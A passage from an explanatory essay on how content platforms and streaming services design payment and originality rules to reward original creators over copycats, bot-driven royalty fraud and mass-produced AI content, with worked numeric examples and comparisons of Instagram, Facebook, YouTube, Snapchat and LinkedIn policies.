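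This is the easiest of the three rules to run because the platform has to observe only what each item earns. However, it rewards scarcity, and a copy of the potter's hit could clear the threshold as easily as the hit itself. The threshold also gives suppliers a reason to buy fake engagement. An item that would earn $18 needs only $2.14 more to collect $9, so fake engagement that supplies the difference is worth up to $11.14. Counting only revenue from established accounts would make faking engagement more expensive.

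Chaimanowong tested the bonus only in the model and simulations. The paper contrasts the bonus with an existing program, the Shutterstock Contributor Fund, which shares income from licensing images to AI developers in proportion to how much each contributor supplied. Payment by volume can reward people for submitting AI images in bulk.

### Passing a copy's income to its source

The rules so far favor scarce or useful work, whoever had the idea. A platform that can match a copy to its source can instead let the copy run and send some of its income to the originator. Suppose a hit and its n copies split R dollars equally, and a fraction φ of each copy's income goes to her. She receives

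R(1 + φn) / (n + 1)

Under this rule, the originator receives at least φR however many copies appear, whereas a fixed demotion guarantees her no such minimum. In the $1,500 example, a φ of two thirds guarantees the $1,000 she needs to break even. If copies cost $1 each, imitators would make 499 of them and she would get about $1,001.

Sharing income also works with less accurate detection. To deter a $1 copy by withholding its income, the platform had to catch 99.87% of copies. If it instead sends the originator all the income from the copies it recognizes, she breaks even once it recognizes two thirds of them. But imitators would still profit from the copies it missed, so they would keep looking for ways to disguise them, and her income would fall if the detection rate fell.

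The best φ depends on what the later creator added. Krogstad, for example, would get five sixths of the dancing rabbit's income. If a translation would have no audience without the original, and the original would have no audience in that country without the translation, the Shapley value gives each side half.

YouTube's Content ID shows that such transfers can work at scale. It processed 2.2 billion copyright claims in 2024, more than 99% of them through automated detection, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Music In Africa's *YouTube pays $12b via Content ID, boosts music monetisation* reports that rights holders chose to earn from the videos in over 90% of cases and had received $12 billion in total by December 2024.

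Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* gives an earlier total of more than $9 billion by December 2022, so rights holders received roughly $1.5 billion a year in between. YouTube paid creators, artists and media companies more than $70 billion over the three years before January 2024, or about $23 billion a year. The periods differ and the figures are rounded, but Content ID probably accounts for around 6% of what YouTube pays out. The share can be much larger in music. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* reported in 2021 that over 30% of the company's recent payments to the music industry came from videos uploaded by users.

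These payments go to whoever controls a reference file, who may not be the originator. Only about 7,700 partners used Content ID in 2024. Claims rose to 2.5 billion in 2025 while the number of eligible rights holders fell (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). A platform that wanted to pay potters and dancers would have to open registration to many more people, including more who would register work they took from others.

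Van der Sar also reports that uploaders who disputed a claim won more than half the time. Disputes are rare and people with strong cases are more likely to file them, so this doesn't mean that most claims are wrong, but it suggests holding the disputed money until someone decides the case. Fake views on a recognized copy earn money for the claimant instead of the uploader, so a dishonest claimant has a reason to buy them. Content ID also can't share what a copy earns elsewhere, such as on a subscription page.

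Some AI outputs draw on many sources without matching any of them. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* proposes that such an output infringes on a work if the AI could not have generated the output without that work in its training data. If very unusual works are rare enough, the share of outputs that depend on any single work shrinks toward zero as the training data grows. A payment rule based on this test would then give most contributors nothing, even if the AI would be useless without their combined work. If highly distinctive works keep appearing, some outputs continue to depend on them. The Shapley value could credit many contributors at once, but Chaimanowong points out that calculating it often means retraining the AI on many subsets of the data.

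### Changing how a pool pays out

Subscription services usually put part of their income in a pool and divide it among artists according to their share of total plays. In September 2024, US authorities charged the musician Michael Smith with using more than a thousand bot accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs. According to court documents, the royalties came to over $10 million. Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, trace the problem to the payment rule, which let each account generate more in royalties than its subscription cost.

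Suppose 1,000 listeners pay $10 a month and play 300 songs each, and the service puts 70% of the fees in a pool divided by share of plays. An operator buys a $10 subscription for a bot, which plays the operator's songs 10,000 times. Those are 10,000 of 310,000 total plays, so the operator collects about $226 of the $7,007 pool. If the service instead divides each listener's $7 only among the artists that listener played, the operator gets back $7 and loses $3. An operator who bribes a real subscriber to play certain songs can likewise collect no more than that subscriber's $7.

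Dividing each fee separately makes a play by a light listener worth far more than one by a heavy listener. Ghosh and colleagues designed a rule called ScaledUserProp to reduce the difference. It credits every play at the same rate until a listener's plays have used up the whole $10 fee, and it sets the rate so that the total still equals the pool. The service thereby takes a larger cut from light listeners. With three listeners and a $21 pool, each play pays the artist:

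| Rule | Listener with 100 plays | Listener with 300 plays | Listener with 800 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total plays | 1.75¢ | 1.75¢ | 1.75¢ |
| Each fee divided separately | 7.00¢ | 2.33¢ | 0.88¢ |
| ScaledUserProp | 2.75¢ | 2.75¢ | 1.25¢ |

Ghosh and colleagues proved that both alternatives make fake and bribed listeners unprofitable. They also proved that no rule can both do this and always keep artists' pay per play within a fixed ratio. They compared fraud-resistant rules on the listening histories of about 583,000 people. ScaledUserProp was the fairest, especially when the service kept a substantial cut.

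They also examined a rule that splits each fee equally among all the artists a listener played. It stops bots too, but it rewards operators who use many names. If a listener plays the potter's podcast and one imitator, each gets half. If the imitator spreads the same plays over nine names, the imitator gets 90% of the fee.

A service needs only its existing listening records to divide each subscriber's fee separately. SoundCloud has paid some independent artists this way since 2021. In 2024, Spotify instead stopped paying for songs with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year. That removes small payments for mass-produced songs, but also for a beginner's first recordings.

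Separate fees also protect the potter's income from copies of other people's work, unless her own listeners play them. But if real people play a copy of her work, the imitator still gets paid, because neither rule depends on whose work it was. To address this, a service would have to combine separate fees with payments from a copy's earnings to its source.

Free short-video feeds are harder to protect this way, and Ghosh and colleagues leave ad-funded services to future work. Their defense works because a fake subscriber costs a fraudster at least as much as it can earn them. A fake viewer on a free app costs almost nothing, so a fraudster can profit at the advertisers' expense even if the platform limits each account's payout to the advertising money it brought in.

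## Enforcing originality rules on accounts and channels

Demoting a copy costs an imitator only what the copy cost to make. An originality rule, which limits reach or pay for accounts or items that a platform judges unoriginal, can also take away what the imitator's account has built up. In the $1,500 example, a $1 copy earned $750 if the platform missed it. Suppose each detected copy also costs the imitator an account worth A dollars. If the platform detects copies with probability p, copying loses money when

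p > 749 / (750 + A)

If operators who are caught lose only what the copy would have earned, the platform has to catch 99.87% of copies to make copying unprofitable. If they also lose an account worth $5,000, catching 13% is enough. But if they can replace the account for $100, they lose only $100 more, and the platform has to catch 88%.

Judging accounts also reduces the effect of a detector's random errors. Suppose a detector catches 60% of copies and wrongly flags 2% of originals, and each account posts 30 items a month. If the platform penalized every flagged item, about 45% of honest creators would lose reach on at least one item each month. If it acted only on accounts with at least ten flags in a month, random errors would cause it to penalize fewer than one honest creator in a billion, and it would still catch 99.9% of accounts that post only copies.

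In practice, a detector's mistakes tend to repeat across an account's videos. One that wrongly flags a critic's reaction video as a copy will probably flag the rest, and an imitator who finds a way to evade detection will use it on every copy. Account-level rules therefore give little protection to honest creators whose whole format looks like copying, and those creators stand to lose much more than one video's reach.

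### What the rules require

In *Helping Creators Find New Audiences* (2024), Instagram conceded that its ranking had given aggregators and large accounts more reach than smaller original creators. It announced that when it found identical posts, it would recommend only the original. It would also stop recommending accounts that posted other Instagram users' work ten or more times in 30 days without materially improving it. In April 2026, Instagram extended the account rule from reels to photos and carousels (posts with several images). An account removed from recommendations now returns to them once most of its posts from the past 30 days are original.

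Facebook announced in *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025) that it would reduce the reach of duplicate videos. Accounts that repeatedly reuse others' work also lose reach on everything they share and are temporarily barred from earning money on the platform.

YouTube followed on October 1, 2026 with a change to Shorts, its short-video feed. Channels that mainly re-upload other creators' videos without significant changes "will likely see less distribution". Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, notes that YouTube did not say what ratio of copies to originals it would use, how far back it would look, or when the change would start. Oberoi (2026), in *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts*, writes that the copies stay online and that creators who cut Shorts from their own longer videos should be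 unaffected.

YouTube already had two monetization rules that apply to whole channels. One covers reused content, and the other covers mass-produced or repetitive content, regardless of who had the idea. YouTube renamed the second rule from "repetitious" to "inauthentic" content in July 2025. It changed the name to "generic or repetitive" content a year later, though a spokesperson said the rules had not changed, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026).

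In 2026, two other companies restricted AI-generated posts rather than copied ones. Snap announced on July 31, in *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026), that Snapchat's video feed would no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos. LinkedIn began limiting the reach of posts it considers generic AI output, and Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* reports that such posts often reach only the author's direct contacts.

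| Rule | What it judges | Threshold and window | Penalty | Notice and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2024 | Identical posts, and accounts | Ten copies in 30 days | Original replaces the identical copy; no recommendations for the account until 30 days after its last copy | Status page; appeal |
| Instagram, April 2026 | Posts and accounts | Most posts in a rolling 30 days | No recommendations | Status page; appeal |
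| Facebook, since 2025 | Posts and accounts | "Repeatedly" or "primarily" unoriginal; no number | Less reach for copies; less or no recommended reach and no pay for the account | Page showing risk of penalties; appeal |
| YouTube Shorts, October 2026 | Channels | "Primarily" re-uploads; no number or window | Less reach in the Shorts feed | No status page |
| YouTube pay rules | Whole channels | No number | No pay; removal in exceptional cases | Written notice; channels can reapply |
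| Snapchat, July 2026 | Videos | Wholly AI-generated | No recommendations | Not stated |
| LinkedIn, 2026 | Posts | Generic AI style; no number | Reach often limited to direct contacts | Authors see that members flagged a post |

Of these measures, replacing a copy with its original helps originators most, because it gives them the copy's recommended views instead of only taking those views from the imitator. Instagram does this only when the original is fairly new and both sound and picture match, so a new voiceover prevents the swap. Instagram also planned to label reposts with a link to the original creator, but it let the reposting account remove the label.

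### Counting copies

Instagram's two thresholds catch different accounts. Here are three invented ones:

| Posts in 30 days | Ten-copy limit | Majority test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 copies and nothing else | Passes | Fails |
| 12 copies and 188 original memes | Fails | Passes |
| 40 copies and 41 cheap AI images that copy nobody | Fails | Passes |

The majority test is fairer to the busy meme account, but the third account can use low-effort filler to hide its copies. A platform could prevent this by weighting posts by views. If the 40 copies bring in 95% of the account's views, the filler no longer helps. YouTube's human reviewers do something similar when they check a channel's most viewed videos and the ones that make up most of its watch time.

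A majority test also needs a better detector than a fixed limit does. The detector that catches 60% of copies would have only an 82% chance of flagging more than half the posts on an account that posts 30 copies and nothing else.

If a platform doesn't publish its threshold for copied posts, imitators can't stop one copy short of it. But honest creators can't tell how much borrowing is safe, and the largest operators can find the threshold by testing it with spare accounts. Publishing the threshold while keeping the detector's details secret seems a better compromise, provided that the platform counts copies by operator. Otherwise, if the threshold were ten copies a month, an operator with ten accounts could post nine from each, or 90 in total, without reaching it.

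The window determines how quickly an account can recover. Suppose an aggregator posts one copy a day for 30 days, then switches to one original a day. It passes the rolling majority test after 16 days of originals, while the 2024 rule would have made it wait 30 days after its last copy. The newer rule gives aggregators more reason to change, since each original they post brings them closer to recovery. It also shortens the penalty for those who plan to start copying again.

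Instagram also lets accounts recover by removing unoriginal posts. This helps honest people correct mistakes, but an account may keep the followers its copies attracted. The AI comedian Tiffany Sloan's account, for example, kept its followers after all its posts had disappeared. YouTube's pay rules address this by barring creators from encouraging engagement with violating content and then deleting or hiding it. A platform with a rolling window could keep counting deleted copies until they would have left the window.

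### Penalties and operators who return

Removing an account from recommendations hurts it in proportion to the share of its audience that doesn't follow it. This penalty would have cut Facebook's troll farms off from most of the people they reached. It does much less to an aggregator with a million followers, because Instagram's rules don't change what followers see. Facebook reduces the distribution of everything an account shares, which is harsher for such aggregators, though it hasn't said how large the reduction is.

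Platforms also disagree about whether a creator's permission should matter. In 2024 Instagram exempted publishers that had licenses or explicit permission from creators. YouTube denies pay for reused content even when the original creator agreed to it, because its test is whether the channel added anything. An originator who earns money by licensing her videos would prefer Instagram's approach, since a publisher that loses reach or pay has less reason to buy a license.

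Removal is the harshest penalty, but it can come after a channel has already drawn a large audience. In January 2026 YouTube terminated 16 channels that together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to Constantin. Gupta (2026) reports in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* that YouTube acted under its rule on mass-produced content, so the figures don't show how much of the channels' material was copied.

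YouTube can delay payments for up to 90 days while it investigates a violation. It can also deduct improper earnings from a channel's unpaid or future earnings. An operator who abandons the channel after being paid keeps the money. Holding back part of every new channel's income for a few months would let YouTube recover more, but honest beginners would also have to wait for their money.

Operators can also come back under new names. YouTube forbids creators who have lost pay or a channel from using other channels to get around the penalty, and threatens to terminate all their channels if they do. The rule works only if YouTube can tell who runs each channel. Suppose each copy costs $1 to make and earns $50, and the platform penalizes the account after the tenth copy. The account makes a $490 profit before the penalty, even with perfect detection. If a replacement account costs $100, the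 operator still makes $390 each time and can treat the penalty as a running cost.

Facebook's figures suggest that removed accounts can reappear quickly. It removed around 10 million profiles impersonating large content producers in the first half of 2025. Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) puts the total for the year at more than 20 million, so Facebook removed at least as many in the second half. Reports of impersonation involving large creators fell by 33%, which is better evidence of progress than the number of removals, but that figure doesn't cover creators as small as the potter.

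Pay thresholds can make it harder for an operator to start again with a new account. From February 2027, channels will need 10 million qualified Shorts views in the previous 90 days to share in YouTube's Shorts revenue pool, PPC Land reports. The operator's new channel would have to meet that requirement before earning from the pool. The potter would also have to meet it, and keep meeting it, because YouTube will check every month. Like TikTok's minimum, this requirement may exclude more originators than imitators.

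### Who the rules misjudge

Instagram and YouTube both consider whether the uploader changed borrowed material enough. Instagram's *Original Content Guidelines* suggest checking whether the post would be virtually the same without the uploader's contribution. If so, the uploader needs to contribute more. This check catches posts that only add borders, watermarks or speed changes. But it could miss a reskin like the AI rabbit version of Krogstad's dance, because the video looks very different without the rabbit. Reviewers should also check what would remain without the borrowed material, which in this case would be a rabbit with no dance.

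Meme accounts face the opposite risk. Instagram accepts a meme as original if its maker adds a joke, context or point of view, but admits that "we may not always get it right". PetaPixel's *New Instagram Policies Target Reposted Content* notes that a meme may circulate on X or Tumblr for years before reaching Instagram, which can make its first source impossible to identify. In such cases, a platform could judge the latest account only on what it added, without deciding where the meme originated. Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, advised aggregators who have nothing to add to use the repost button or publish jointly with the creator, both of which credit the originator.

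Constantin reports that some creators who never show their faces, but whose videos are entirely human-made, believe YouTube's crackdown on AI slop has reduced their reach and that its algorithm now favors hosts on camera. Their complaints don't establish how many people lost reach or why, but the written rules make the concern plausible. YouTube's pay rules accept reused material if the creator is visible or explains what they added. Facebook treats reels with borrowed clips as original when they focus on a creator who appears on screen and presents something new.

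A face on screen used to be reasonable evidence that a person had taken part in making a video. AI can now add a face in minutes, so requiring one burdens a person who narrates clips off camera more than an operator who uses an AI presenter. The unedited recording of the narration would be better evidence.

Errors matter less if creators can get them corrected quickly. In *'Sexy jail' and performative transparency*, Are (2026) surveyed 100 people who post pole-dancing videos, asking them about Account Status, the page where Instagram shows its decisions and takes appeals. Asked whether being able to appeal had improved their experience, 72% said no, 22% maybe and 6% yes. Some reported that Instagram flagged videos again after approving them on appeal. One said answers had taken from less than a day to more than two weeks.

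These creators were appealing decisions about nudity, and Are recruited them mainly through her own Instagram account and a clothing brand's, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The survey shows how the same tool can fail in practice, but not how often originality appeals fail. Two weeks is nearly half of a 30-day window and longer than many short videos stay popular. A platform should decide originality appeals within a day or two, restore lost trial traffic when it was wrong, and record the result so that its software doesn't flag the same video again.

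Figures on wrongful originality penalties are scarce. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the precision of its enforcement in the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was mistaken. These figures cover violations such as nudity and violence. Originality decisions may be less accurate, because a reviewer can recognize nudity in a single post but has to find a second post to establish copying. The same detector can wrongly flag original work and also miss copies. When Instagram extended its rule, Filipino creators worried about wrongful flags, while others complained that it was already missing copycats, radar.ph reports.

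YouTube has piloted a program that lets some creators with terminated channels rebuild their presence, according to *The latest news we announced in October*. The program limits the damage from a mistaken termination, but the creator may still have to win back an audience.

### AI-made posts and copied posts

Snapchat's rule and Instagram's rule would catch mostly different people. Suppose 100 uploads are AI-made and 80 are copies, with 20 uploads counted in both groups. A perfect rule against AI-made posts would stop only those 20 copies, along with 80 uploads that copied nobody, while a perfect rule against copying would stop all 80 copies and allow the 80 AI-made originals.

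Snapchat would probably stop recommending Garilao's AI kitten stories. A ban on AI-made videos may even push some imitators back to plain re-uploads, which take less work than a reskin.

YouTube's rule against repetitive content applies to a third group, channels whose videos are too similar to one another. An imitator who copies 30 creators can have a varied channel, so YouTube needs its separate rule on reused content to cover that case. YouTube allows the potter to film at the same wheel with the same opening every week, as long as the substance changes. In July 2026 YouTube also clarified that channels with AI personas posing as doctors, lawyers or other experts can't earn money, which addresses deception rather than copying.

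LinkedIn's rule comes closer to a rule against copying in one respect, because it also targets videos already popular on other platforms that people repost with generic business advice. An example is footage of construction accidents with a few lines about workplace safety.

LinkedIn has published more results than Snapchat, but they are hard to interpret. It reports that it correctly tagged generic content 94% of the time in early tests, and The Decoder points out that nobody outside the company knows how often it wrongly tags legitimate posts. If a tenth of posts are generic and LinkedIn wrongly tags 1% of the rest, about 9% of its tags would be wrong. If it wrongly tags 6% of the rest, more than a third of its tags would be wrong.

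On July 30, 2026, LinkedIn added a button that lets members report a post that "seems like AI slop". Members used it more than a million times within weeks, and LinkedIn says the reports, together with changes to its detection, cut views of content it classifies as slop by 40%, according to TechSpot. Members may have seen less slop, or authors may have learned to write posts that the classifier misses. Determining which happened would require hand-checking a sample of the posts members saw.

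Anyone can also misuse reports by flagging a competitor. According to TechCentral.ie, LinkedIn tells authors when members have flagged a post but doesn't disclose how flags affect its reach. A safer design uses reports only to choose which posts to examine, so that even many hostile reports can't lower a post's reach by themselves.

Facebook's main evidence of success is that views of original reels, and time spent watching them, about doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. This is encouraging for originators, but if views of all reels also doubled, originals gained no share of views. Like Instagram's 75% figure, this increase can't be used to determine how much the rules contributed.

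### The platforms' mixed incentives

A platform can sell the same advertisement on a copy as on the original, so it gains little in the short run by distinguishing between them. Enforcement costs money, and cutting off a popular aggregator may reduce viewing time. Replacing an identical copy with the original avoids that risk, because the viewer sees the same video and the platform still sells the ad. This may be one reason Instagram was willing to do it.

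Over several years the incentives change, because a platform needs originators to keep supplying new hits. Advertisers may also leave, and YouTube warns its creators that everyone's earnings suffer when advertisers lose trust. Platforms are therefore believable when they say they want to keep original creators, but how much a company will spend to keep them depends on how far ahead it plans.

Many of these companies also provide tools that make imitation easy. YouTube made AI creation tools a priority for 2026 while promising to do more to fight slop, according to Android Central's *YouTube will help creators use AI in 2026*. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram lets users opt out of AI remixes of their posts. An opt-out protects only creators who find the setting, so the potter's videos could be available for remixing without her knowledge.

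Snapchat no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos, but videos that people edit or enhance with its own AI tools remain eligible and carry a label. This favors Snap's products, but it also has a practical justification, because Snap knows which videos its tools altered and has to guess about the rest. An outsider could test which reason matters more by making the same edit with Snap's tool and a competitor's, labeling both videos, and comparing their reach.

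When LinkedIn introduced the slop button, it also replaced its own AI feature for enhancing posts with a proofreader meant to preserve the writer's voice (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). LinkedIn's members come partly to judge one another's expertise, so generic writing threatens its business more directly than it would threaten an entertainment platform.

Platforms can also use enforcement data for other purposes. Constantin reports concern that Google could train its own video models on the answers to YouTube's viewer survey on AI slop. If it did, creators and viewers who helped identify slop would be helping to make future slop harder to recognize. A platform could reduce this concern by committing in writing to use such ratings only for ranking and enforcement.
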